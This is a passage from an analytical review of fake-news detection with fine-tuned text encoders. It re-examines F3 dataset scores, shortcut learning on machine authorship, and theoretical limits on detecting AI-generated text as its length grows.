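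The differences between encoders are small. RoBERTa has the highest mean and is highest or tied for highest in five of the eight rows. On human posts, the four models are within 0.015 of each other, which is about five posts in a test set of 322. Even the smaller version of DeBERTa came within 0.006 of RoBERTa's mean, so the results do not justify choosing one architecture over another.

### Scores on late texts

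| Late texts | BERT | CT-BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 0.5816 | 0.3139 | 0.5695 | 0.5836 | 0.5121 |
| LLM articles, minor | 0.6791 | 0.7202 | 0.7353 | 0.7590 | 0.7234 |
| LLM articles, major | 0.7509 | 0.7604 | 0.7855 | 0.7509 | 0.7619 |
| LLM articles, critical | 0.7720 | 0.6482 | 0.7722 | 0.6480 | 0.7101 |
| Human posts | 0.6287 | 0.6890 | 0.6043 | 0.6273 | 0.6373 |
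| LLM posts, minor | 0.9561 | 0.9641 | 0.9880 | 0.9561 | 0.9660 |
| LLM posts, major | 0.9418 | 0.9413 | 0.9302 | 0.9450 | 0.9395 |
| LLM posts, critical | 0.8970 | 0.9213 | 0.9859 | 0.9205 | 0.9311 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.7759 | 0.7448 | 0.7964 | 0.7738 | 0.7727 |

The scores on human-written texts are the most worrying. Three encoders scored 0.57 to 0.58 on late human-written articles. If their errors fell evenly on real and fake articles, each classified about 190 of 330 correctly, compared with the 165 expected from random guessing.

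For the three encoders that worked, scores fell by 0.24 on human posts and 0.22 on human articles. Articles did much worse than posts only among LLM variants, where scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on articles and by no more than 0.02 on posts.

Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of classes, which affects macro-F1. For LLM articles, the share of fakes rises from 62% among the early texts to 88% among the late ones. A detector that caught 97% of fakes and passed 97% of real articles in both periods would have a macro-F1 of 0.97 on the early mix and 0.94 on the late one. The change in mix would explain about 0.03 of the average drop of 0.24. The rest has to come from the texts or from chance.

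### A training run that failed

The class counts bear out the suspicion that CT-BERT labelled every human article "real". With *s* as the share of real articles, the formula for a one-label detector reproduces both of its scores:

- Early articles: *s* = 5,106 / 6,885 = 0.7416, and *s* / (1 + *s*) = 0.4258.
- Late articles: *s* = 151 / 330 = 0.4576, and *s* / (1 + *s*) = 0.3139.

The earlier calculation uses the whole collection, but the test portion has the same class balance, with about 511 real and 178 fake, and also gives 0.4258. Matches to four decimal places on two sets with such different class proportions are almost certainly not a coincidence.

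Failures like this are a known problem. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports large differences between runs that varied only in the random seed, which sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training texts. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found that changing only the seed sometimes produces a useless model, especially when BERT-large, which CT-BERT is based on, is trained on a small dataset.

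The cause is less certain. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces the instability to vanishing gradients, where the values used to adjust each weight shrink almost to zero and learning stalls, and rejects the common explanation that small datasets are to blame. An unlucky start is therefore a serious alternative to the single epoch as the explanation for CT-BERT's failure, though a short training run would also have left the model little time to recover.

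*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) screened for such failures when fine-tuning BERT-large for five epochs at the same learning rate as the F3 study. It treated a run as failed if the score was close to or below that of a classifier that always picks the most common label, and it averaged five successful runs. By that rule, CT-BERT's run on human articles would be discarded. Discarding failed runs hides how often a method fails, so it is best to report how many were discarded.

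Without CT-BERT, the average on human-written articles rises from 0.70 to 0.79 for early texts and from 0.51 to 0.58 for late ones. CT-BERT therefore lowers the four-model averages that Lucas and colleagues use to compare encoders with LLMs acting as detectors.

CT-BERT, which had extra training on tweets, did well on early LLM-written articles, so the failed run is not evidence against encoders trained on tweets. It scored highest in both periods on human posts, the type of text closest to its extra training. On late posts it led the next best model by 0.06, more than chance in the choice of 2,293 test posts would normally produce. But each model was run only once, so a lucky seed could also explain this lead.

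### Averages that do not add up

CT-BERT has the lowest mean score of the four encoders on late texts, at 0.7448 (its eight scores add up to 5.9584). The preprint lists the mean as 0.8698, which would make CT-BERT the best by a wide margin. That figure is too high by 0.1250, exactly one eighth, which would happen if one of the eight scores had been entered 1 too high, though the paper offers no way to confirm this.

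The mistake also affects the whole group's average on late texts, which should be 0.7727, not the 0.8039 printed in the preprint. The early-text means have smaller errors, the largest for RoBERTa, whose printed mean is 0.9575 against a recalculated 0.9438. The group's early mean should be 0.9240, not 0.9283. With both group means corrected, the encoders' average score drops by 0.15 from early to late texts, compared with the 0.12 that Lucas and colleagues report.

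The ACL Anthology, which hosts the paper by Lucas and colleagues, posts a notice on a paper's landing page when the paper has an erratum or a revised version, according to its guide *Requesting Corrections* (2021). The landing page for this paper has no such notice.

Even a correct mean is a poor summary, because six of the eight scores in each row are for LLM variants. On late texts, the group averages 0.84 on the six LLM sets and 0.57 on the two human sets, which gives an overall mean of 0.77.

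### How much one article can change

A score on a test set is an estimate of how the classifier would do on all similar texts, and the estimate gets rougher as the test set gets smaller. For a simple share, such as accuracy, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of test texts. About 95% of the time, the true share lies within two standard errors of the measured one. The standard error of macro-F1 has no formula this simple, but it behaves similarly when the classes are fairly balanced.

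For late human articles, with *p* at 0.58 and *n* at 330, the margin is about ±0.05. The three working encoders are probably better than chance, but the best and worst of them differ by 0.014, or about five articles. For the 2,293 late human posts, the margin is about ±0.02.

The late LLM articles are a different matter. There are 186 in total, and the published counts do not show how many belong to each level. An even division would give about 8 real and 54 fake articles per level. Suppose that a detector wrongly passes 3 of the 54 fakes. Its macro-F1 then depends heavily on how many of the 8 real articles it gets right:

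| Real articles correct, out of 8 | F1, real | F1, fake | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.927 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.936 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.944 | 0.785 |
| 6 | 0.706 | 0.953 | 0.830 |

Classifying one more real article correctly raises macro-F1 by between 0.045 and 0.057, because macro-F1 gives the real class half the weight and that class has only eight articles here. The encoders' scores on late critical variants range from 0.648 to 0.772, a difference that could come from two or three articles. BERT and DeBERTa both score 0.7509 on late major variants, which is unsurprising when so few different scores are possible.

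Four correct out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 78%. If results on the fake articles are held fixed, that range corresponds to a macro-F1 of roughly 0.60 to 0.84, which includes every score in the late LLM article rows. Pooling the levels would help only a little, since 12 correct out of 23 still gives a range of 33% to 71%. The articles are also not independent, because they derive from at most 151 true stories and one difficult story can cause errors at several levels.

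The fall from about 0.97 on early LLM articles is still too large to be easily explained by chance alone, and it appears for all four encoders at all three levels. However, the encoders were tested on the same articles, so the twelve scores are not independent evidence. It is reasonable to conclude that the classifiers did worse on late LLM articles, but it is much less clear whether their scores fell by 0.15 or 0.35.

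The margin of error for a small test set also does not cover differences between training runs. Lucas and colleagues report one run per model, with no error bars, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the random seed. Repeating each run five times and reporting the range would have shown how much of the 0.02 difference between RoBERTa and BERT on early human articles was noise.

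Larger collections of late human-written articles exist. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on using knowledge of persuasion techniques to detect disinformation, introduces MultiDis, a dataset of 1,256 credible articles and 630 containing disinformation, all from 2024 or later. If the encoders were as accurate on a test of that size as they were on the late articles, the margin of error would fall from about 0.05 to 0.02.

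The shortage of true LLM-written articles is harder to fix. Measuring a classifier's success rate on them to within five percentage points would take about 380 per level, but the F3 study has about 8. Its 151 late true articles could have produced up to 453 paraphrases, but only 23 passed the filter. At that rate, a large enough test would need about 7,500 true articles to start from, or a filter that rejects fewer faithful paraphrases.

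## Do the scores measure falsehood or machine authorship?

Testing on more articles would make the F3 scores more precise, but it would not show what the encoders had learned to recognise. A fine-tuned classifier can learn any feature that correlates with the label, including signs that an LLM wrote the text or was following a particular instruction. Much of the published success in detecting machine-written fakes seems to depend on these signs. In the clearest case, a RoBERTa detector that caught nearly every machine-written fake also flagged three quarters of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories as fake. But authorship can't be the whole explanation, because detectors trained only on human writing still classified most machine-written stories correctly.

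### Style can identify the writer

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster et al., 2019) tested stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Researchers had used it to identify authors and to detect lies, since people tend to write differently when they deceive. The paper argues that a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so its style may reveal that a machine wrote the text but reveals little about whether the text is true.

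Their detector was Grover, a language model for news that doubles as a classifier. It reads from left to right, unlike BERT, but they fine-tuned it on labelled examples in much the same way. In one test, they took CNN articles that came with questions about their content and had Grover write an answer to add to each article. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The set-up imitates an honest user who accepts only a writing assistant's correct suggestions and a malicious user who accepts only its false ones.

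The detector told true machine-written answers from false ones with 71% accuracy. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%, but part of the difference came from length. Annotators called an answer false if any part of it was false, so false answers were longer on average, and a classifier given only the length scored 56%. The detector's accuracy on false answers of up to ten words was 62%. Schuster and colleagues then replaced the true machine answers with human-written ones, so that the detector could succeed by telling machine writing from human writing, and its accuracy rose to 83%.

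Their other test reversed statements in New York Times articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting the same number where a negation was plausible according to a small GPT-2 model. The detector scored 53% when articles had two such edits and 65% when they had ten. It did far better at detecting that GPT-2 had extended an article, with 95% accuracy even when the extension was a single sentence.

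A volunteer with access to outside sources reached an F1 of 0.84 on the CNN articles, compared with 0.68 for a volunteer given only the detector's input and 0.71 for the detector itself. These figures are rough because there was only one person in each role. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since the inserted negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the edited New York Times articles that readers wrongly accepted.

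Style is not a strong guide to falsehoods written by people either. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that Potthast and colleagues (2018) achieved an F1 of 0.78 when they used style to separate hyperpartisan from mainstream news, but only 0.46 when they used it to identify fake news.

Schuster and colleagues gave Grover the same kind of prompt every time and never instructed it to write anything false, so its false answers were mistakes. Later LLM datasets use one instruction for true texts and another for false texts, which could make the two kinds differ in style.

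### True stories that ChatGPT paraphrased

Su, Zhuo and colleagues made the machine-written fakes in GossipCop++, their celebrity news dataset, by giving ChatGPT the title and description of a human-written fake and asking it to make up an article. They then trained ten encoders on real human-written articles, fake human-written articles and fake machine-written articles. Because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, a classifier could bring its loss on those articles close to zero by recognising machine writing, whatever the story was about.

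RoBERTa-large detected 99.88% of the machine-written fakes but 77.97% of the human-written ones. All ten encoders had a similar gap, detecting at least 97.9% of machine-written fakes and between 56% and 78% of human-written ones. Su, Zhuo and colleagues then tested the detectors on true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. RoBERTa-large wrongly labelled 75.76% of them as fake, compared with 19.09% of real articles written by humans.

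Two of the researchers compared 100 originals from each dataset with their paraphrases and rated them almost equally readable, authentic and newslike. They evidently did not notice the traces that triggered the detectors.

The detectors distinguished between real and fake machine-written articles, so they were not flagging everything an LLM had written. RoBERTa-large classified 24% of the machine-written real articles as real but only about 0.1% of the machine-written fakes, and BERT-large classified 53% and 0.6% as real. The detectors could have been responding to truth, or to how ChatGPT produced the articles. ChatGPT wrote the fakes from a headline and a sentence or two, and the real articles by paraphrasing complete articles.

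To look for the cause, Su, Zhuo and colleagues measured features such as punctuation, word length and emotional language. Most of these features separated machine-written fakes from human writing, both real and fake, but far fewer separated human fakes from human real news. A simple classifier using the features caught 95.79% of machine fakes and 47.33% of human fakes. Without the features that distinguished machine fakes from human fakes, it caught 86.51% of machine fakes and 53.89% of human fakes, and its accuracy on human real articles fell from 77.09% to 71.51%. The remaining features did not distinguish real news from fake news well.

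Adding paraphrased true stories to the training data helped much more. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 24.24% to 90.70% on machine-written real articles and from 77.97% to 84.46% on human-written fake ones. The other nine encoders also improved on both. But Su, Zhuo and colleagues give before-and-after figures only for these two kinds of text, so the effect on human-written real news is unclear.

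### Changing the training mix

Su, Cardie and Nakov varied the proportions of human and machine text in the training data and tested every detector on real and fake articles of both kinds. Their results also show how the remedy affects accuracy on real news written by humans. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on GossipCop++, in percent. The third and fourth columns show the share of human-written and machine-written training articles that were fake, which is all a classifier could learn about falsehood from authorship alone. These shares are calculated from the training mix, which always had as many real articles as fake ones.

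| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Fake share, human | Fake share, machine | Human real | Machine real | Human fake | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | 50% | none seen | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| All human | Half machine | 33% | 100% | 80.7 | 19.5 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
| All human | All machine | 0% | 100% | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Half machine | All human | 67% | 0% | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
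| Half machine | Half machine | 50% | 50% | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| Half machine | All machine | 0% | 67% | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| All machine | All human | 100% | 0% | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |

The detector missed most fakes by one kind of author, human or machine, when its training data included real news but no fakes by that kind of author. When half the real news was machine-written and all the fakes were human-written, it caught 20.44% of machine fakes. When the real news stayed the same but all the fakes were machine-written, it caught 26.19% of human fakes. In the last row, it had learned to treat machine writing as a sign of real news and caught 4.4% of machine fakes. The encoder and the test articles were the same throughout, so the change in training data turned a detector that caught nearly all machine fakes into one that missed nearly all of them.

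The training mix with equal amounts of all four kinds of article makes authorship useless as a clue to falsehood. Compared with the second row, it raised accuracy on machine real articles from 19% to 87%. It also lowered accuracy on human real articles from 81% to 67%, so the detector flagged a third of true human-written stories as false. Some of that loss may come from training on half as many human real articles, since machine real articles replaced the others.

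Even in this mix, the detector correctly classified more of the machine-written articles (87% of real and 99% of fake) than of the human-written ones (67% and 84%). Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that the truth of machine-written news may be easier to judge. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT produced the real and fake articles from different prompts. Su and colleagues also note that machine-written articles, especially fakes, tend to be shorter than human ones, and that length alone might help separate real machine-written articles from fake ones.

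### What detectors learn from human writing alone

A detector trained only on human writing can't learn to associate machine authorship with either label. Trained this way, RoBERTa-large was about as accurate on machine-written articles as on human-written ones (first row of the table), and eight of the ten encoders in this setup detected a larger share of machine fakes than of human fakes. This is the best evidence in either study against the idea that detectors of machine fakes only recognise machine authorship.

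But the scores don't show that these detectors recognise falsehood. ChatGPT wrote its fakes from the headlines of human-written fakes and its real articles from human-written real ones, so each machine text kept the people, events and much of the vocabulary of its source. A detector that had learned what false celebrity gossip tends to be about would do well on both the human and the machine texts.

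Tests on another subject support this reading for some encoders. Su, Cardie and Nakov took detectors trained on human-written celebrity news and tested them on PolitiFact++, their political news dataset. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on real articles written by humans fell from 83.71% to 31.44%, but it still labeled as real 74% of the true political stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. A detector that responded to truth would be unlikely to reject most true stories in their original wording and accept most of them in ChatGPT's.

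BERT-large lost 40 points on human real articles, but RoBERTa-base lost 9, ELECTRA-large 7 and ALBERT-large 5. The political test set has only 194 human real articles, and they are much longer than those in GossipCop++.

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human-written articles when the test data will resemble the training data, and adding some machine-written articles when it will not. They base the second recommendation on a smaller accuracy gap between the celebrity and political news test sets. For RoBERTa-large, adding machine-written articles narrowed the gap on human-written real news from 52 points to 44, but it also lowered accuracy on political news from 31% to 22%. The gap narrowed because accuracy on celebrity news fell even more.

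### How far a detector will follow a false cue

Researchers call this behaviour shortcut learning. A random split does not expose it, because the test data have the same pattern as the training data. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the LLM Llama 3 rewrite both true and false items from 16 datasets. They then arranged the data so that a cue went with one label in training and with the opposite label in the test.

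When the cue was ordinary LLM rewriting, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3% and DeBERTa's from 80.2% to 11.2%. A detector that ignored the cue would have stayed near its original score, and one that relied only on the cue would have scored about 0%. Three methods designed to reduce bias did little better, scoring between 15% and 23%. Human checkers agreed with the original label on 91% of the rewritten texts they examined, so changes in meaning explain little of the fall.

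Asking Llama 3 for a formal or informal tone lowered BERT's score even further, to 8.8%. Asking it to write like a young or an old person lowered the score only to 73.4%, probably because the imitation was so poor that human judges could barely tell which age was intended.

This is a worst case, because Wan and colleagues reversed the cue completely, which is unlikely to happen outside a laboratory. They also kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and they didn't test whether that would make the content or the shortcut easier to learn. Their results show that the vectors BERT and DeBERTa produce already contain enough information about LLM rewriting for a classifier to depend on it.

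### What the F3 labels reward

Lucas and colleagues tested human-written and LLM-written texts separately, so a classifier could not score well just by detecting machine authorship. But they labeled each LLM-written text by the instruction that produced it, either to paraphrase a true story or to distort one. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting which instruction the LLM had received.

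The prompts probably affected the style of the texts. The minor paraphrase prompt asks for a concise summary, and the other paraphrase prompts ask for new wording based on the key facts. The perturbation prompts ask for changes to the facts, and in the study's published example they also added alarming language such as "complete disaster". If this example is typical, an encoder could separate the paraphrased texts from the perturbed ones by length and tone, without using their claims.

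RoBERTa's results on late posts are the strongest sign that the scores reflect machine authorship rather than falsehood. Its pretraining news ends in February 2019 and its fine-tuning data end in September 2021, so it had no information about later events. It still scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on LLM variants of posts from after September 2021, but only 0.60 on human-written posts from the same period. The variants were generated with the same LLM and prompts as those in the training data.

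Exaggeration and alarm are common in real disinformation, so learning to recognise them is arguably more than a shortcut. How useful it is depends on whether propagandists write the way GPT-3.5-turbo does when asked to distort a story. We cannot tell from the score of 0.60 on late human posts, because the study apparently used separate classifiers for human and LLM text.

The quality filter may have widened the gap between the two groups by removing borderline cases. A paraphrase needed a consistency score of at least 0.61 to stay in the dataset, a limit that Lucas and colleagues calculated from the scores themselves:

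limit for real = (90th percentile + interquartile range − standard deviation) / 2

The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores, and the standard deviation both measure how spread out the scores are, regardless of how high they are. If every paraphrase had scored 0.1 higher, the percentile would rise by 0.1, the other two terms would not change, and the limit would rise by only 0.05. So 0.61 is not the point at which a paraphrase becomes accurate, and nobody showed that the paraphrases below it were false. The encoders' scores of around 0.97 on LLM variants are for texts that an automatic judge with access to the source had already found easy to separate.

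Human-written texts have no prompt traces, but a classifier can use other shortcuts, such as topic. Among the early human articles, 5% of the COVID-19 stories are fake, compared with 40% of the political ones. Labelling every COVID-19 story real and every political story fake would give a macro-F1 of 0.61. Giving every article the same label would give at most 0.43, and the three working encoders scored about 0.80. The late articles all come from fact-checking sites that mostly cover politics, so the topic rule would no longer help, which may account for some of the fall to 0.58.

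### Variants of one story on both sides of the split

The random split of the early F3 texts may also have put variants of one story in both the training and the test data. Lucas and colleagues generated 43,272 variants, or six for each of 7,212 stories, and about 3.8 per story survived the filter. If they trained one classifier on all three levels of change, a test variant with three other surviving variants of the same story had a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of having at least one of them in the training data. The chance was at most 70% if they trained a separate classifier for each level.

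Recognising a story helps a classifier only if the story's variants tend to have the same label. A complete set of six has three real and three fake variants, so recognition would not help much there. However, the filter left few complete sets among the political articles. Only 681 of a possible 7,371 paraphrases of the 2,457 true political stories survived (9%), compared with 77% of the distorted versions by the same calculation. Those 681 paraphrases cover at most 681 stories, so at least 1,776 stories have no "real" version in the dataset. A classifier that recognised one of these stories from training and labelled it "fake" would always be right.

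The COVID-19 articles are much better balanced, with about 79% of paraphrases and 71% of distorted versions surviving. Overlap could therefore have raised the scores on early articles, mainly for political stories, but by an unknown amount.

Overlap with the training data can't have raised the scores on late texts, because Lucas and colleagues trained on nothing from that period. Scores on late LLM-written posts stayed high, so overlap doesn't explain how well the encoders did on posts. Scores on LLM-written articles fell to between 0.71 and 0.76. We would expect this drop if overlap or the difference between political and COVID-19 stories had raised the early article scores, but the evidence is weak because there are only 23 true late articles.

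All of this is inferred from how the dataset was built and from the pattern of scores. Lucas and colleagues did not examine which features the encoders used, and they made variants only from true stories, so a faithful rewording always has the label "real". An easy test would be to have GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase false stories with the same prompts and run the trained encoders on the results. If the encoders labelled these stories real, they had learned to recognise paraphrasing, whereas if they still labelled them false, they had learned something about the content. Keeping all variants of a story in one portion of the data would remove the overlap.

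### Why some studies found machine fakes harder to catch

Su, Zhuo and colleagues found machine-written fakes easier to detect than human-written ones. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Detection*, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Lies*, found the opposite. The studies trained their detectors on different texts and gave the LLM different source material, which partly explains the disagreement.

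Jiang and colleagues used a RoBERTa detector trained on human-written news. It missed 0.07% of 23,525 fake articles written by people, a set that seems to include articles it had trained on. They then had ChatGPT make three kinds of disinformation. The simplest was a summary of a human-written fake article in a formal, journalistic tone. The second merged a fake article with a true one. For the third, ChatGPT took the people, places and dates from a true story, rebuilt the events around the 2028 US presidential election, and wrote the result in the styles of CNN, Fox News and Reuters.

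Zhou and colleagues tested a CT-BERT-based detector that won a 2021 competition to detect COVID-19 fake news. They condensed human-written misinformation into short descriptions of the story, its purpose and its evidence, and had GPT-3 write new posts and news items from these. The detector missed 27 of 500 machine-written items and 2 of 500 human-written ones, a statistically significant difference.

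| Study | Training text | Material for the machine fakes | Human fakes missed | Machine fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su, Zhuo and colleagues | Human, plus machine fakes | Headlines of human fakes | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Su, Cardie and Nakov | Human only | Headlines of human fakes | 22.2% | 14.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Human only | Human fakes, polished | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| Same | Human only | Human fakes merged with true stories | 0.07% | 15.4% |
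| Same | Human only | True stories with invented events | 0.07% | 77.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Human only | Short descriptions of false claims | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The figure of 77.9% overstates how many articles got past the detector. It corresponds to 445 of 571 stories, but ChatGPT wrote three versions of each story, each in a different voice. The detector missed 300, 290 and 379 articles in the three voices, or 969 of 1,713 (57%), which is still a poor result. The 77.9% is probably the share of stories for which at least one version passed as real.

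Differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. The first two rows show RoBERTa-large tested on machine fakes from the same dataset. It missed 0.1% of these fakes when its training data included machine fakes but no machine-written real articles, and 14.6% when it trained only on human writing. The first detector could learn to treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood, a shortcut that was unavailable to Jiang's and Zhou's detectors.

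The rest seems to depend largely on the LLM's source text. Detectors trained on human writing caught most of the fakes that ChatGPT made from human-written fakes, but they missed more as the share of true material grew. This fits the explanation that such detectors respond to the subject and wording a text keeps from its source. F3's distorted variants all come from true stories, so an encoder trained only on F3's human-written texts would probably miss many of them. Lucas and colleagues do not report that test.

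The human baselines also differ. Jiang's and Zhou's detectors made almost no mistakes on human-written fakes, so they had almost no room to do better on machine-written ones. In Jiang's human-written data, all the real news comes from Reuters and all the fake news from unreliable websites, so a detector could separate them just by recognising Reuters' house style.

The misses follow the same pattern. The detector labelled 66% of the fakes written in the voice of Reuters as real, compared with 53% for CNN and 51% for Fox News. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as political bias in favour of centrist news. A preference for Reuters' style would produce the same result, and their data can't separate the two explanations because Reuters was the only centrist voice they tried.

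In Zhou's study, 21 of the 27 machine-written items that the detector missed mention authorities such as a government or the World Health Organization. Many read like official announcements, with calm, unemotional wording, and 13 mix facts with falsehoods. This suggests that the detector associated an official tone with truth. However, GPT-3 mentioned governments and experts more often than human writers did throughout the dataset, so some of these mentions would be expected even if they had no effect on the detector. Zhou and colleagues also found rare cases in which GPT-3 disputed the false claim it was supposed to spread, for example by writing that no scientific evidence supported it. Classifying such a text as real is arguably correct, although it counts as a miss.

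Neither Jiang nor Zhou included any true texts in their tests of machine writing. Zhou and colleagues report a precision of 1.00, but any detector would get that score because a test with only false texts cannot produce false alarms. A detector that flagged every text would have scored higher than theirs, with a recall of 1.00 instead of 0.946. A test on machine-written true stories about COVID-19 would have shown whether the detector could distinguish them from false ones or tended to flag both.

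## Are short posts harder to classify than long articles?

Short posts are somewhat harder when the task is to tell machine writing from human writing. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) compared detectors on news and social media in seven Central European languages. Its best multilingual DeBERTa had an AUC of 0.994 on news and 0.948 on social media, where the average human-written post had only nine words. It is much less clear whether short posts are also harder to sort into true and false. The F3 encoders kept their scores on late LLM-written posts but lost about a quarter on late LLM-written articles. The posts and articles also came from different sources, so length may not explain the difference.

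### Why length helps to identify machine writing

An LLM and a person can write the same sentence, so one sentence rarely settles who wrote it. But LLMs prefer some wordings slightly more often than people do, and these small differences add up. Suppose that at certain points in a text a writer chooses between two equally good wordings, and that an LLM picks the first 55% of the time and people pick it 45% of the time. A simple detector labels a text "machine" if the first wording is in the majority. With independent choices, and as many machine texts as human ones, it does this well:

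| Choices in the text | Texts classified correctly | TV | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 25 | 69% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 101 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 401 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines total variation distance (TV) as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same group of texts. TV is 0 if people and the LLM write exactly alike and 1 if no text could come from both. For a single choice, the LLM produces the first wording with probability 0.55 and people produce it with probability 0.45, so TV is 0.10.

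The last column comes from a bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved for every possible detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector flags some set of texts. Its recall is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. These probabilities differ by at most TV, by the definition of TV, so recall is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner of the ROC plot whose two equal sides are 1 − TV long. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the formula above.

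If TV is 0.2, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. The limit is stricter at the low false positive rates that a platform would need. With 1% of human texts wrongly flagged, a detector can catch at most 21% of machine texts at a TV of 0.2 and 91% at 0.9.

These values are upper bounds, and even the best detector may not reach them. In the one-choice example, the best detector's AUC is 0.55, below the bound of 0.595. In general, the best AUC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and the upper bound, so for a TV of 0.2 it is between 0.60 and 0.68.

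Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as LLMs imitate people more closely. To test this, they estimated the total variation distance (TV) between GPT-2's output and the web text it was trained to imitate. There are far too many possible texts to count directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Larger versions of GPT-2 had a smaller TV at every sequence length they tried. But this grouping discards nearly all the information in a text, so the true distances must be at least as large as these estimates and could be much larger.

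### More text raises the ceiling

The bound applies to whatever the detector examines, whether that is one sentence, one article or a hundred posts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues on this point. If the detector receives *n* independent samples from the same author, the TV between human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast:

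TV for *n* samples ≈ 1 − exp(−*n* × *I*)

Here *I* is the Chernoff information, a measure of how different the two kinds of writing are per sample. It is above zero unless the two are identical, so the ceiling on AUC rises towards 1 as the amount of text grows. The amount required can be large because it grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If an LLM halves that distance, the detector needs four times as much text.

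Sentences in one article are not independent samples because they share a topic and a style, so the tenth sentence adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues account for this in a second theorem, where the number of samples required rises with the dependence between them. Ten posts on different subjects may therefore be better evidence than one article of the same total length.

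Their experiments mostly support the theory, though one result is weaker than it looks. They took 500 passages each from BBC news and Wikipedia and had an LLM continue the first 50 tokens of each passage. They then used the frequencies of word sequences to calculate that the best detector's AUC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample that small, so even two samples by the same person would hardly overlap, and much of the increase probably comes from the estimation method.

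Tests of real classifiers give more convincing evidence that longer texts are easier to classify. OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors, fine-tuned on GPT-2 output, improved from an AUC of about 0.5 on the shortest texts to about 0.9 on the longest. A simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two texts by the same author instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered the larger RoBERTa detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

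A platform could classify an account's posts together instead of one at a time. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, say that a fake account's history could add evidence, since an LLM probably wrote the older posts too. But they note that propagandists often take over real people's accounts, whose older posts are human-written. Pooling the posts would then make the new ones look more human.

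### Why this does not work for truth

Each extra word helps a provenance detector because the LLM chose that word too. Extra words may not help a classifier detect falsehood, because most of the words in a false story can be accurate. In the machine-written Eastmere story, the real and fake versions differ only in whether the Sunday closure of the library is "permanent". If a reporter adds 300 accurate words about the council's budget to both versions, those words are equally likely in each and don't help identify the false one.

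The difference is easy to see as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a text is under one label than the other. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its parts:

- **Provenance:** 1.02 × 1.02 × 1.02 × … , which reaches about 7 after 100 words and 52 after 200.
- **Veracity, one false word:** *r* × 1 × 1 × 1 × … , which stays at *r* however long the text gets.

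For an encoder that has never seen the council's minutes, *r* is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues proved the bound on AUC for any two distributions of text, so it still holds for true and false stories. But the total variation distance between them need not approach 1 as the stories get longer. A real classifier may even do worse on longer stories, because it has to find one informative word among several hundred.

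Length helps if falsehood runs through the whole text. A website that invents everything in a breathless style leaves traces in each sentence, so a longer article contains more of them. Chakraborty and colleagues included Kaggle's fake news collection in their tests of how length affects separability, and such a collection could easily show the same improvement with length as machine writing. But these traces are evidence of the source's style, and a careful liar who imitates Reuters's style would not leave them. Longer articles also contain more claims to check, which helps a fact-checker with outside sources but not a classifier that receives only the text.

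### Tests on posts of 500 characters

Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues studied short news-like posts, usually 260 to 520 characters long, because propagandists often seed social networks with them. They took articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and had an LLM continue each one from its first ten words. They then cut both the human and machine versions to 500 characters so that length could not reveal the author, and kept each machine text in the same data split as its human counterpart.

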